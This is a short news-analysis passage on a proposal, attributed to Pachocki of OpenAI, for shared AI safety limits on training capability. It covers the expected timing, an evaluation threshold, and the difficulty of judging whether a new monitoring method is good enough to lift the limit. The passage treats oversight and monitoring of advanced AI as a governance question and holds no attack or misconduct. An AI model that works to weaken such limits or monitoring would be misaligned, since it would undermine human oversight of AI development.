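Pachocki thinks AI could bring a surge of advances in this first stage of training as soon as 2027, and doubts that AI-assisted safety research will keep pace, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. His proposal would need agreement before then, including on when the limit should end. An evaluator could report that a model had reached 0.70, but deciding whether a new monitoring method was good enough to let developers go further would take the same expert judgement as an overall safety assessment. The company closest to the limit would have the most to gain from a favourable decision.
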